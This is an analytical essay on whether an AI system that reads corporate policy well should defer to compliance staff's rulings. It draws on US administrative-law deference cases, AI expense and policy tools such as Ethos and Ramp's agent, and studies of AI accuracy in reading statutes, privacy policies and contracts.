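# Should an AI System Defer to Compliance Staff When It Reads Company Policy Better Than They Do?

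## The question: who should follow whose reading of a company's rules

Most large firms employ compliance staff to keep the firm and its employees within the law and the firm's own rules. These staff train their colleagues, look into complaints and answer questions about what the rules permit, such as whether a buyer may accept a supplier's football tickets or a manager may hire her cousin. Judging by Mondaq's *How will AI impact compliance in 2026 and beyond?*, an ordinary day might include sorting whistleblower reports by urgency and deciding whether an employee's conflict-of-interest form needs more detail.

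In the United States, companies also have a legal motive for employing such people. When an employee breaks the law, the state of the company's compliance program can affect whether prosecutors charge the company and how large a fine it pays. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), a section of the federal sentencing guidelines, a program counts as effective only if the company puts specific individuals in charge of its daily operation, gives them direct access to the board, and gives employees a way to report crimes or ask for guidance. Prosecutors who use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) ask what guidance on compliance policies employees can get and whether employees know when to seek it.

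A company usually has a short, general code of conduct and, below it, policies on particular subjects such as gifts or travel, procedures that lay down steps, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), and records of past decisions. Together, these written rules are the company's policy corpus. Different people wrote its parts in different years, so the parts can conflict, and much of it is vague. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, analyzed 10,000 expense policies for *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI*. Only 66% of the policies set a daily cap on meals, the most common kind of expense, and only 7% gave an allowable amount for flights. Ramp advises companies to replace words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" with dollar amounts, which suggests that such words are common.

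Somebody has to decide what the vague parts of a company's rules mean. The sentencing guideline has no clause on who should do this, and companies make their own arrangements. Crane reserves the right in its *Code of Conduct* (2026) to "interpret the Code at its sole discretion". The software company SAP tells suppliers that its Office of Ethics & Compliance can answer questions about its partner code, though the office cannot give legal advice. A ruling is a reading of a policy that compliance staff issue as the company's official one.

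### AI systems as readers of policy

Employees with a question about company policy used to ask a person or search the documents themselves. Some companies now give them an AI system to ask. Radical Compliance's blog post *AI Chatbots and Policy Management* covers one of the better-described cases, a chatbot called Ethos at an unnamed global IT services firm with 23,000 employees. The post is an audience member's account of a presentation by the firm's compliance leaders at a professional conference. The team built Ethos with a tool for corporate legal departments and gave it the company's compliance policies. They tested it on one policy at a time, expanded the testing to more executives and regions, and released it worldwide at the start of 2024. Employees asked it 3,300 questions in the first 18 months. That is a modest total, about one question for every seven employees, but the rate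 was far higher than before the chatbot arrived.

During testing, someone asked whether it would be all right to fly a foreign government official to Hawaii for $400. Ethos approved the trip because the price was under the $500 limit on entertainment. It missed that a free holiday for a foreign official looks a lot like a bribe.

The team also ended up rewriting policies to suit the chatbot. Compliance officers are usually advised to keep policies short and simple so that employees will understand them, but Ethos gave better answers when the policies were longer and more precise. Radical Compliance observes that employees at this firm now deal with the policies through the AI system rather than directly.

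Ethos only answers questions, but other systems also act. *Ramp Debuts AI Agents Designed for Company Controllers*, published by PYMNTS, reported that Ramp announced its first agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in July 2025 and promised that they would enforce expense policies automatically. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent retrieves the policy text relevant to each card payment or reimbursement claim and compares it with the receipt, the merchant, the attendees and the trip. It then recommends approval, rejection or review by a person, citing the rule it applied. A company can let the agent approve clearly permitted expenses by itself. The agent passes the case to a human reviewer if the policy or the claim is too unclear.

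Adoption appears to have been quick, though the evidence comes from marketing and may be overstated. Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* reports that over 1,000 finance teams were using the agent within six months of launch. By 2026, according to Ramp, its agents were reviewing more than a million expenses a month, and three out of four in-policy expenses went through without human review. In launch publicity carried by FF News, a finance manager at Quora described moving from manual review of every transaction to having the agents review them first.

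Ramp also promises that reviewers always have the final say. That is strictly compatible with the other figures, but reviewers never look at most permitted expenses, so the agent's reading of the policy is the only one applied to them.

Neither system sees all of a company's policies. The IT firm kept its human resources policies out of its chatbot, Ethos, because they vary with local law and the team judged them too complex for it. Ramp converts a customer's policy into a separate document for the agent, recommends a length of about 10 pages, and removes text that doesn't bear on enforcement. An old FAQ could easily be lost in that conversion, and the agent cannot follow hyperlinks. The agent's document can also contain notes that employees never see. For example, an accounting executive at the software company Glia told Ramp that only certain teams get their phone bills reimbursed, and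 that this was better left out of the employee version. Employees who text a policy question to Ramp's service get an answer drawn from the employee version, so a company can end up enforcing slightly different rules from the ones it explains to employees.

### An invented example: the conference pass

The following case is invented, and so is the company in it. A supplier offers an employee a free pass to an industry conference. The pass is worth $180. Four documents in the company's policy corpus bear on the offer:

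- The code of conduct caps gifts from suppliers at $100.
- The travel policy allows "reasonable hospitality".
- An old FAQ treats conference passes as training.
- A ruling from compliance staff classes a $180 pass as a gift, which puts it over the cap.

An AI system that has read all four documents gives a best reading that conflicts with the ruling. On this reading, the cap applies to gifts and the FAQ puts conference passes under training, so the cap does not cover the pass. Even if the FAQ is too old to rely on, $180 for admission to a working event could count as reasonable hospitality.

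This argument is decent but far from conclusive. Whoever wrote the FAQ may have been thinking of passes the company buys for its own people, which give no supplier influence. A code of conduct normally outranks an FAQ. If the cap is meant to stop suppliers from buying goodwill, a $180 pass may buy about as much as a $180 dinner.

The numbers are realistic. NAVEX's *Gifts and Entertainment Sample Policy* (2024), a template from a compliance software vendor, allows courtesy gifts with a market value under $100, and the law firm Fisher Phillips describes limits of $50 to $100 as not uncommon. The disagreement is realistic too, because real rulebooks classify conference passes differently. Indiana University's *Guidelines for Gifts and Gratuities* let employees accept small items worth less than $100 in total over a year, and a separate entry permits waived conference registration where the university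 benefits from the employee's attendance. The University of Southern California counts waived conference fees as hospitality. The ethics rules for US executive branch employees, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include gifts of training in their definition of "gift". Under that definition the AI system's main argument fails, because a pass can be both training and a gift. A reader who knew only the four invented documents could not tell which of these approaches the company had meant to follow.

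### Deference in belief and deference in action

The AI system could defer to the ruling. Deferring to someone's reading means giving it weight because of who gave it, beyond the force of the reasons offered. Suppose compliance staff explain that the FAQ concerned only passes the company pays for, and this explanation leads the system to revise its reading. The system has been persuaded, and the same explanation from an intern should have had the same effect. If the system moves further towards the ruling than the explanation warrants, because the explanation came from compliance staff, the extra movement is deference.

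Deference in belief means accepting the other's reading as correct. In the example, the system would conclude from the compliance staff's ruling that the pass really is a gift under the code. Such deference can also be partial: a system that was fairly confident the ruling was wrong might become less confident after learning who issued it.

Deference in action means acting on another party's reading whether or not one thinks it correct. A system that defers in this way tells the employee to decline the pass, or rejects the claim for it, even if it thinks the ruling is wrong. People often do the same. An accountant who thinks the tax office misreads a rule may still file her client's return the way the office wants, without pretending to agree. The system can likewise apply the ruling and report, through whatever channel the company provides, that it reads the documents differently.

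An argument against one kind of deference may not count against the other. If the AI system reads policy better than compliance staff, that is a direct reason for it not to take their word on what the policy means. But that doesn't settle whether the system should approve the pass against their ruling, because people can be right about a rule and still have no authority to override the person whose job is to apply it.

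### Two directions of following

So far the question has been whether the AI system should follow the ruling made by compliance staff. Another question is whether the staff should follow the system's reading, and answering yes to one doesn't require answering no to the other. Suppose the system applies the ruling on Monday and sends the staff its argument, and they withdraw the ruling on Friday. If the argument convinced them, they did not defer to the system. If they could not fully follow the argument but took the system's word because they knew it had a strong record on similar questions, they deferred to it in belief. In either case, the system was right to apply the ruling on Monday, and the staff may well have been right to withdraw it on Friday.

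Compliance staff and the system cannot both defer to each other in action on the same case at the same time. If they did, compliance staff would approve the pass because the system reads it as training, and the system would reject it because compliance staff had ruled it a gift. They would still disagree, with their positions swapped. The employee has to know before the conference starts whether she may go, so the company needs some order of precedence for action, even if it wants both sides to share their opinions freely about what the rules mean.

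### Expertise and accountability

Companies usually have two reasons for giving compliance staff that precedence, and courts have used versions of both to explain why they defer to government agencies. The expertise rationale is that compliance staff are more likely than anyone else to read the rules correctly. The accountability rationale is that they are the ones who must explain the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

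The expertise rationale depends on comparative interpretive competence, which is the ability to find the relevant rules, read them correctly and apply them consistently to similar cases. As long as compliance staff are clearly better at this than the AI system, their ruling on the conference pass is good evidence that the pass is a gift, and the system should lower its confidence in its own reading. If the gap narrows, the rationale weakens. The ruling is still evidence, but so is the system's contrary reading, and much may depend on the type of question (Ethos could find a spending limit but could not spot a possible bribe). If the system becomes reliably better, the rationale becomes a reason for compliance staff to defer to the system, because it supports following the better reader, whether human or machine.

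Vendors already claim expertise for their AI systems. NAVEX, for example, calls its policy assistant a "first-line internal compliance expert". We need evidence to judge whether any current system deserves that description, and some of the published figures could not provide it even in principle. Ramp claims accuracy above 99% for early customers without defining a correct decision, and its dashboard tracks how often reviewers agree with the agent. Agreement with reviewers cannot show that an AI system reads policy better than they do, because the score falls whenever the system is right and the reviewer is wrong.

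The accountability argument, by contrast, holds where a board or a regulator can ask compliance staff why they classed the pass as a gift, and the staff face consequences for a bad answer. It weakens where answering becomes a formality, because nobody asks or because the person who answers had no real part in the decision. Radical Compliance raises the possibility that this was happening at the IT firm, where some employees may have consulted Ethos mainly to have a record that would let them blame the AI if something went wrong.

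Accountability would reverse only if the duty to answer passed to the AI system or to someone behind it, such as the vendor. Practitioners mostly rule out the AI system. Cherud Wilkerson, a compliance executive writing in *Compliance Week* in July 2026, holds that AI "cannot own accountability" and that people must sign off on regulatory reports and carry the liability. He is surely right that reading policy better does not by itself transfer the duty to answer, though one can doubt whether a signature achieves much. Even if an AI system outperformed every compliance officer in the country, the board would not call on it to answer. U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors also treat performance and accountability as separate questions. They ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, and how the company monitors and enforces accountability over the AI's use.

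The two rationales also support different kinds of deference. Expertise is a reason to defer in belief, and also in action, since it is generally sensible to act on the reading most likely to be correct. Accountability is a reason to defer only in action. An AI system may have an excellent reason to apply a compliance officer's ruling because the officer will have to defend it before the board, but that does not make a conference pass a gift. So if the AI system became the better reader while compliance staff remained accountable, the staff should believe the AI system about the pass, and the AI system should keep rejecting the pass until they change the ruling.

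## Why interpreters are deferred to: the reasons courts have given

American courts have argued since the nineteenth century about when one reader of a rule should defer to another. The question usually comes up in lawsuits against federal agencies. Congress passes a statute, an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it and writes detailed regulations under it, and someone who objects to the agency's reading of either text sues. The judge can read the text herself, but she must also decide whether to give the agency's reading any weight beyond the arguments for it. An AI system faces much the same choice when compliance staff have ruled that a conference pass is a gift.

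In this comparison, compliance staff resemble the agency because they run a program day to day and have already given their answer. The AI system resembles the judge, who comes to the dispute from outside with a general skill in reading. The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because a judge can overrule an agency, while an AI system usually cannot overrule compliance staff. Scholars have also not explored it much. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that writers on the subject have mostly asked how AI will change administrative law and have neglected what administrative law could teach about delegating decisions to AI.

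### Experience and informed judgment

The Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) concerned seven employees of a meatpacking plant in Fort Worth. After their regular workday, they stayed in or near the company's fire hall three or four nights a week in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare, and the men could sleep, play pool or dominoes, or listen to the radio. The company paid them about fifty cents for each alarm they answered. They sued for overtime, which raised the question whether waiting for a fire is work under the Fair Labor Standards Act.

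Congress had left such questions to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator to enforce the Act, and he had published a bulletin on idle time. He thought the men's time on call counted as work, except when they were sleeping or eating. The Court held that his view could not bind a judge but deserved respect, because he had "more specialized experience and broader investigations and information" than a judge is likely to get from a single case. The judge was considering one fire hall, while the Administrator had also considered telephone operators with a switchboard at home and watchmen at lumber camps in the off season.

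Under *Skidmore*, how much respect the Administrator's view deserved depended on how thoroughly he had considered the question, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave the view "power to persuade". Thoroughness and consistency are signs of a reliable reader, and a judge can give credit for them even where she cannot fully assess the argument, which is deference in belief. If she adopts the view because its reasoning is valid, the argument has persuaded her and she is not deferring. Courts and scholars still disagree about whether *Skidmore* was meant to protect deference or persuasion.

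The Supreme Court also gave a reason that doesn't depend on who reads better. The Administrator would use his own reading when deciding which employers to take to court. If judges used a different one in private lawsuits, employers would face two standards for the same conduct, and the Court wanted very good reasons before allowing that. Likewise, if a company's compliance staff are going to discipline an employee under their reading of the gift policy, an AI system doesn't help her by telling her the pass is fine, even if the system is right.

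### Expertise and political accountability

Forty years later, the Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) established a much stronger form of deference. The EPA had changed its reading of "source" in the federal clean air law so that a whole factory could count as one source of pollution. A company could then install a dirtier machine if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court upheld this reading. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently.

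The opinion's core justification, included in the National Constitution Center's excerpt, is that judges "are not experts in the field" and belong to neither political branch of government. The EPA employs engineers who know more about smokestacks than a court does. Whether to accept dirtier air for cheaper factories is also a political choice, and the people who make it should answer to voters. Agencies do so through the President, but federal judges hold office for life.

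The two reasons can lead to different results when an agency changes its mind. Under *Skidmore*, an agency's interpretation gets less weight if the agency has reversed itself, because a reader who has given two opposite answers to the same question was wrong at least once. In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court held that the EPA's reversals did not reduce the deference it was owed, since an agency ought to keep reconsidering whether its policy is wise. This makes sense if the agency is making a choice that the statute left open, but very little sense if it is reporting what the statute has always meant. Compliance rulings have the same ambiguity. A team that classed conference passes as training one year and as gifts the next looks unreliable if its job is to find the meaning of the code, but not if its job is to decide questions the code left open.

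### Authorship and uniformity

Justice Elena Kagan gave the fullest list of reasons in the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about agencies that interpret their own regulations. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had won disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder and wanted them backdated to his first application in 1982. The outcome depended on whether some newly found service records were "relevant" under a regulation. A lower court had accepted the Department of Veterans Affairs' interpretation. The Supreme Court kept the general practice of deferring to agencies, but told the lower court to examine the regulation more closely before doing so. Only four of the nine justices, including Kagan, joined the part of the opinion that explains the reasons for deferring.

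Kagan's first reason was that the agency wrote the rule: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." The people who drafted a regulation often remember what they meant it to cover. She conceded that this works poorly if the drafters never thought about the question, many years have passed, or the agency used to read the regulation differently.

Kagan put more weight on expertise, especially judgment about policy. Airport security rules in the United States, for example, restrict liquids and gels in carry-on bags. A dictionary won't settle whether a jar of truffle pâté counts, but it helps to know why liquids are dangerous and whether a hijacker could use the jar the way he might use a soda can. Agencies can investigate questions like this, talk to the people affected, and check how their own specialists handled similar ones. She also repeated the argument from political accountability.

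Her remaining reason was uniformity. Six federal appeals courts once had to decide whether police captains counted as salaried employees, which would deny them overtime. The test in the regulation was whether a captain's pay was "subject to" deductions for misconduct. Four courts thought it was enough that the police manual allowed deductions, and two required a realistic chance that the department would make one. A captain's right to overtime therefore depended on where he worked. An early official reading would have prevented most of this disagreement, whether or not it was the best reading.

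Chief Justice John Roberts did not join Kagan's list, but he supplied the fifth vote for the next part of the opinion, which sets limits on deference. There the Supreme Court held that when the reasons for deferring do not apply, judges should give an agency's reading only as much weight as its persuasiveness justifies. This may be the most useful idea in the case for this report. Even an official interpreter is owed deference on a particular ruling only if the reasons for deferring hold for that ruling.

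### How the expertise argument can reverse

The argument from expertise compares how much two readers know. When the Court heard a challenge to *Chevron* in January 2024, Kagan defended the doctrine by saying that "agencies know things that courts do not", and that this was its basis. Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), two lawyers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, quote the remark as an example of misplaced humility. In an earlier version of their article, *Judicial Humility & Reticence in Administrative Law* (2024), they argue that the gap in knowledge between agencies and courts is too small to justify deference. The two sides disagree about the size of the gap, but both treat it as relevant. If judges came to know more than agencies, the same argument would support agencies deferring to judges.

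In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Roberts, writing for six justices, held that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Jacobi and Mickel describe the courts' new task as finding the single best reading of a statute, whether or not it is ambiguous. Judges may still learn from an agency. Roberts described an earlier era in which the executive's views could inform a court's judgment but not supersede it.

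*Loper Bright* is weak evidence about whether judges or agencies read statutes better, though. Nobody had given both the same statutes and scored their answers. The Court assigned the competence to judges by relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires judges to decide questions of law, and on what it took to be their traditional role.

It is also unclear how much the official doctrine affects results. Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026) compared agencies' success in court under successive doctrines since the nineteenth century and found no consistent association between doctrine and success. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* points to some evidence that *Chevron* did help agencies in the lower courts. Both could be true. Agencies and their opponents consider the current doctrine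 when choosing which cases to fight, so a doctrine could matter a good deal without changing how often agencies win.

### Knowing the subject and reading the text

Kagan and Roberts disagree less than it seems if they have different skills in mind. Nachmany (2024), in *Deference to Agency Expertise in Statutory Interpretation*, finds three kinds of expertise in the *Chevron* cases: scientific knowledge, familiarity with policy and the interest groups around it, and skill in interpreting texts. He argues that only interpretive skill is relevant to what a statute means, and that courts deferred to agencies for decades because of the other two.

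One of Kagan's examples shows the difference. A company can win exclusive rights to sell a drug if the drug contains no "active moiety", roughly the part of the molecule that does the medical work, that the Food and Drug Administration has approved before. One company had bonded an approved moiety to lysine, an amino acid, and the question was whether the result was a new active moiety. A chemist can explain what the bond does to the molecule, and a lawyer can work out whether the regulation's list of attachments that don't count is complete or only gives examples, but either working alone could easily get the answer wrong.

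The questions about the conference pass divide in the same way. Some are about the text, such as whether the code of conduct outranks an old FAQ, whether any document defines "gift", and whether "reasonable hospitality" creates an exception to the $100 cap. Others are about the subject, such as how suppliers use conferences to win over buyers and which favors have caused trouble in the past. The advantage people claim for AI systems is mostly in answering questions about the text. The chatbot Ethos made a mistake about the subject when it approved the trip to Hawaii.

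Even if an AI system reads policy better than compliance staff do, the staff's ruling could still deserve a good deal of belief. The ruling would be strong evidence about what a supplier expects in return for a pass, but weak evidence about how the FAQ fits with the code. How much the system should defer depends on which of these they disagree about. The system can often tell if the staff gave reasons for their ruling, but it has to guess if they only wrote "this is a gift".

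Nachmany's conclusion seems too strong outside the reading of statutes, and perhaps even there. In another of Kagan's examples, a federal regulation entitles wheelchair users to lines of sight "comparable" to those of other spectators, and the question is whether a basketball arena has to let them see over fans who stand up. Close reading only partly answers that question. A sensible answer also has to weigh the cost of different seating against the value of seeing the game, and it helps to know something about arenas. Similarly, skill at reading texts isn't enough to derive a dollar figure from "reasonable hospitality."

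Somebody has to judge whether the text leaves a question open, and reading better affects that judgment in two opposite ways. Kagan writes in *Kisor* that even very hard regulations often have a right answer for a judge willing to do the work, so a better reader should find fewer open questions and have less need to defer. But a better reader also notices conflicts that others miss. A manager who knows only about the $100 cap will think a $180 pass is an easy case. An AI system that has also found the FAQ and the travel policy can see that it isn't, so it may have more reason than the manager to ask compliance staff.

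### The dispute over what survives

*Loper Bright* left *Skidmore* in place. *The New Era of Skidmore Deference*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, describes the older case as resurrected. But the justices did not explain what respect for an agency's view requires if judges must also find the best reading themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that the appeals courts had started to diverge within a year. In a dissent that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports with approval, Judge Patrick Bumatay accused his colleagues of reviving *Chevron* under the alias "Skidmore deference".

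McGinnis and Pillari (2026) want the Supreme Court to stop judges from giving weight to an agency's view because it is the agency's. An agency could still educate a judge. They argue in part that technical knowledge is now much easier to get, so judges have less need to take an agency's word. In the terms used here, they would keep persuasion and abolish deference in belief. The proposal suits readers who can check every step of an argument better than those who can't. Experienced people are often right for reasons they explain badly, and a judge who considers only the explanation ignores the evidence their experience provides.

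Zaic (2026) proposes, as a compromise, using the agency's reading only to break ties. If a judge has used every other tool and two readings are still exactly level, she should adopt the agency's, so the agency can never defeat the best reading. The solution is neat but unstable. If the agency's view is evidence of what the statute means, it should also count when the readings stand at 51 to 49. If it is not evidence, adopting it in a tie requires some other justification, such as accountability or the convenience of having a settled answer. Under the same rule, an AI system would hardly ever follow compliance staff, because exact ties are rare.

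The Court can now say more in a case about criminal sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which also wrote the guideline on effective compliance programs, publishes sentencing guidelines for federal judges and commentary explaining them. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Court applied the doctrine about agencies reading their own regulations to this commentary, although the Commission belongs to the judicial branch (Beauchamps, 2026). Under *Stinson*, judges must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline. *Kisor* later narrowed the doctrine that *Stinson* had borrowed. Federal public defenders explain in *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) that the appeals courts have split over whether *Kisor* also narrowed *Stinson*.

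Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the gun has a "large capacity magazine", and only the commentary defines this as more than 15 rounds. That definition raised his recommended range from 51–63 months to 63–78. The Supreme Court's docket in *Beaird v. United States* (2025) shows that the justices took the case in April 2026 and heard argument on October 13. The Justice Department agreed with Beaird that the lower court's judgment should not stand, so the Court appointed a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend *Stinson*. The docket lists no decision yet.

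Early reports suggest that *Stinson* may survive in some form, though questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the outcome. Bantz (2026), in *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, wrote that the Court seemed skeptical of ending deference to the commentary, and that some justices worried about thousands of prisoners asking for new sentences. Buehler (2026), in *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*, reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch feared a ruling for deference would blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions against it.

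Beaird's strongest argument has a close parallel in companies. His lawyer, quoted in The Western Journal's *How 1 Single Gun Magazine Could Soon Lead SCOTUS to Upend How Judges Sentence Criminals*, pointed out that amending a guideline requires public notice and comment, four commissioners' votes and 180 days of review by Congress. Congress would have little reason to require all that if the Commission could bind judges by editing its commentary. In a company where the board approves the code of conduct and compliance staff issue the rulings, a ruling that conference passes are gifts fills in a detail, much as the 15-round definition does. But a ruling that lowered the $100 cap to $50 would amend the code without the board's approval, even if staff called it an interpretation.

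### Deference to readings made with AI

In these cases both readers are human, but Frazier (2026), in *AI Deference*, considers what should happen when an agency uses AI to produce its reading. He proposes a Reality Doctrine, under which courts should give no persuasive weight to a reading that AI has generated or substantively informed. He argues that the usual reasons for deference fail here because using AI hinders accountability, lacks informed judgment, and leads to inconsistent interpretations that undermine the rule of law.

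Frazier is concerned with people deferring to AI, the reverse of an AI system deferring to compliance staff. But if he is right about what AI readings lack, human rulings might deserve deference because they have it.

Frazier's point about accountability does apply here, but only as a reason for the system to act on a compliance officer's ruling. However, if the officer put the question to a chatbot and issued its answer as her own, Frazier's objection applies to the ruling itself. The system would then be wrong to give the ruling extra credence as the product of human experience, and it might even be deferring to another copy of the same model.

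The point about informed judgment applies only partly to compliance staff. Staff who have investigated complaints for ten years have the kind of experience that counted in *Skidmore*, and an AI system that has only read the documents does not. But this comparison depends on what each reader knows, and it favors the staff mainly on questions about the subject. Frazier draws the line too broadly even for courts. An agency lawyer might use AI to find a forgotten regulation and then spend a month working out what it implies. AI would have substantively informed her reading, but that reading may still be the most thorough one available. A judge could instead apply *Skidmore* and ask how careful the work was.

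Whether Frazier's charge of inconsistency holds can change with every new model. The charge supports deferring to compliance staff only if they contradict one another less often than AI systems contradict themselves. If they do so more often, *Skidmore*'s preference for consistent readers would favor the AI system.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Frazier's. It proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly tested and documented their AI systems. An agency's claim of expertise would not be enough. Judges would not try to decide whether the AI's reasoning was correct, since they are unable to tell. People harmed by a decision could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

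This seems a better starting point than a flat refusal, and a company could apply it to both the AI system and its compliance staff. It could test the system on past questions and have outside experts review a sample of compliance rulings without knowing who wrote them. The difficulty is establishing the correct answers. An engineer can check a prediction about emissions against a measurement, but the correct reading of "reasonable hospitality" is often what's in dispute. An audit also doesn't settle who is responsible for mistakes it misses.

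### What carries over to a company

The argument from authorship applies poorly to compliance staff. Kagan could assume that the agency wrote the regulation it was reading, but compliance staff often did not write the policies they interpret. Human resources may have drafted the travel policy, and whoever wrote the FAQ may have left years ago. In that case the staff are reading someone else's text, just as the AI system is, though they may still know whom to call. If the officer who issued the ruling also drafted the gift rule last spring, however, her account of its purpose deserves considerable weight, provided she had thought about the question.

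The uniformity argument applies well to companies, since employees in different offices should get the same answer about the same pass. But it only supports having one official interpreter, and an AI system could fill that role too. Once the company has chosen compliance staff, though, uniformity is a reason for an AI system not to act on its own reading whenever it disagrees with them.

The separation of powers has no counterpart between an AI system and compliance staff. *Loper Bright* depends on the idea that judges have their own duty to say what the law is, which neither Congress nor the President can perform for them. No constitution gives an AI system such a duty toward a gift policy, so it cannot cite *Loper Bright* as precedent for overriding compliance staff, even if it reads the policy better than they do. The Court's comparison of judges' and agencies' competence at interpretation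 applies here only as a reason to believe the better reader.

Companies also have less need to guess who should interpret their rules. Congress almost never says who should resolve ambiguities in a regulation, so in *Kisor* Kagan had to presume what Congress would have wanted. A board can use the code of conduct to name the official interpreter and specify which questions must go back to the board.

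The chain of accountability also differs. An agency answers to the President and through him to voters. Compliance staff answer to executives and a board, who answer to shareholders and regulators. This chain is shorter, and a board can question a ruling within days. But the employees bound by the gift policy did not elect the board, so *Chevron*'s appeal to democracy does not apply. A more modest version of the argument still holds, because someone with power over compliance staff can make them justify the ruling, and can replace them if they do it badly.

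## How accurately AI systems read and apply organizational policies

Reading a company's policies well takes several skills. To decide about the conference pass, a reader has to find the four relevant documents, notice that they conflict, extract the facts of the offer (such as what the pass is worth and who is paying), and apply the right rule to those facts. A reader can be excellent at one step and poor at another. Ethos, for example, applied the right spending limit to the Hawaii trip but missed the possible bribe.

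No published trial appears to have compared an AI system with a compliance team on the same questions about the same company's policies. Most direct comparisons between AI systems and people come from other settings, such as the work of judges and examiners. Studies of policy reading each test one or two of the four steps, and several use laws or contracts instead of internal rules.

### Finding every relevant provision

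The best evidence that AI systems can be thorough comes from research on legislation. Legal codes have grown so long that governments often don't know everything in their own. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) at Stanford built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to automatically compile statutory surveys, which list every provision in a legal code that bears on a question, such as every provision that creates a federal crime.

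STARA first splits a code into provisions and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. It then attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions needed to understand each one. The user can narrow the list with keywords, and a language model decides whether each remaining provision is relevant. An ordinary search tool returns only the passages that best match a query, so it can easily miss relevant provisions when there are many.

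Surani and colleagues checked STARA against three surveys compiled by people. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), STARA found nearly everything on the human lists of federal criminal statutes and of reports that Congress requires, with few false hits. It also found hundreds of provisions that the best human datasets lacked. This is the clearest case of an AI system outperforming people at one of the four steps, although it was compared with finished lists, not with people doing the same task under the same conditions. Stanford RegLab (2025) also used STARA with San Francisco's City Attorney to find every report that the city's laws require. Many of these reports were burdensome and served little purpose after decades.

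AI systems do worse when they also have to state what a provision requires. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduces a 268-million-word collection of all 50 states' statutes and a set of labor law questions with known answers. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, answered 68% correctly. In one case it gave the threshold in Colorado's statute as 20 days and wrongly gave the one in the federal model statute as 20 weeks. With suitable prompting, the right provision appeared among a model's top five citations 93% of the time, so much of the difficulty seems to come from understanding provisions after finding them.

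A company's set of policy documents is tiny by comparison, and an experienced compliance officer may know most of it. Exhaustive search mainly helps her find documents that people have forgotten, such as the old FAQ about conference passes.

### Noticing conflicts

Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps, about 52,600 words in all. Each model ran once with a short prompt and once with a detailed prompt that defined "contradiction".

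Across the four combinations, the models flagged 120 supposed contradictions. Two of the researchers checked them and accepted 18, counting borderline cases as errors. The definition helped GPT-5.2 a good deal, raising its precision (the share of flags that are correct) from 9.1% to 26.3%, the lowest and highest figures of the four. An older tool built for this purpose flagged five contradictions, all of them false.

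TikTok's policy contained one of the genuine contradictions. It states that TikTok doesn't share personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. A typical false alarm involved two compatible statements in WhatsApp's policy, one naming an Irish company as the service provider for European users and the other giving a US company as the address for privacy questions.

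A person can check a flagged pair of sentences in a minute, so the low precision may be less of a problem than missed contradictions. Of the 18 genuine contradictions, 15 were each found by only one of the four combinations, and the most precise combination found only five. Nobody had compiled a complete list, so all four may have missed others. The test also covered only contradictions within single documents, while a company's policies often conflict across documents by different authors, such as a code, a travel policy and an FAQ.

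This evidence supports using AI systems to look for conflicts between policies, preferably several times with different prompts, but it does not justify accepting a system's finding that two policies conflict, or that none do, without checking it.

### Extracting facts and applying a company's rules

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) comes closest to testing AI on one company's own rules. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, used 95 guidelines from an unnamed company's playbook for non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which businesses promise to keep information secret. They paired each guideline with each of five real contracts, for 475 decisions about whether a contract complied. The company's legal and business reviewers produced or verified the right answers. Because each question came with its guideline, the test skipped the first two steps and covered only extracting facts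 from the contract and applying the rule.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time when researchers gave it a guideline and a contract and asked only for a verdict. Asking it to think step by step, or to follow one of two standard forms of legal reasoning, did not improve its accuracy.

That accuracy is worse than it sounds. Most of the contracts complied with most of the guidelines, so a program that always answered "compliant" without opening a contract would score 86.5%. It would also be useless, because it would never catch a violation. The researchers therefore rely more on F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real violations that the system catches:

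F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On one contract, which broke only five guidelines, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 56.7% and a precision of 17.6%, so it caught about three of the five violations and raised about 13 false alarms. Its F1 was 26.8 out of 100 on that contract and averaged 42.2 across all five contracts.

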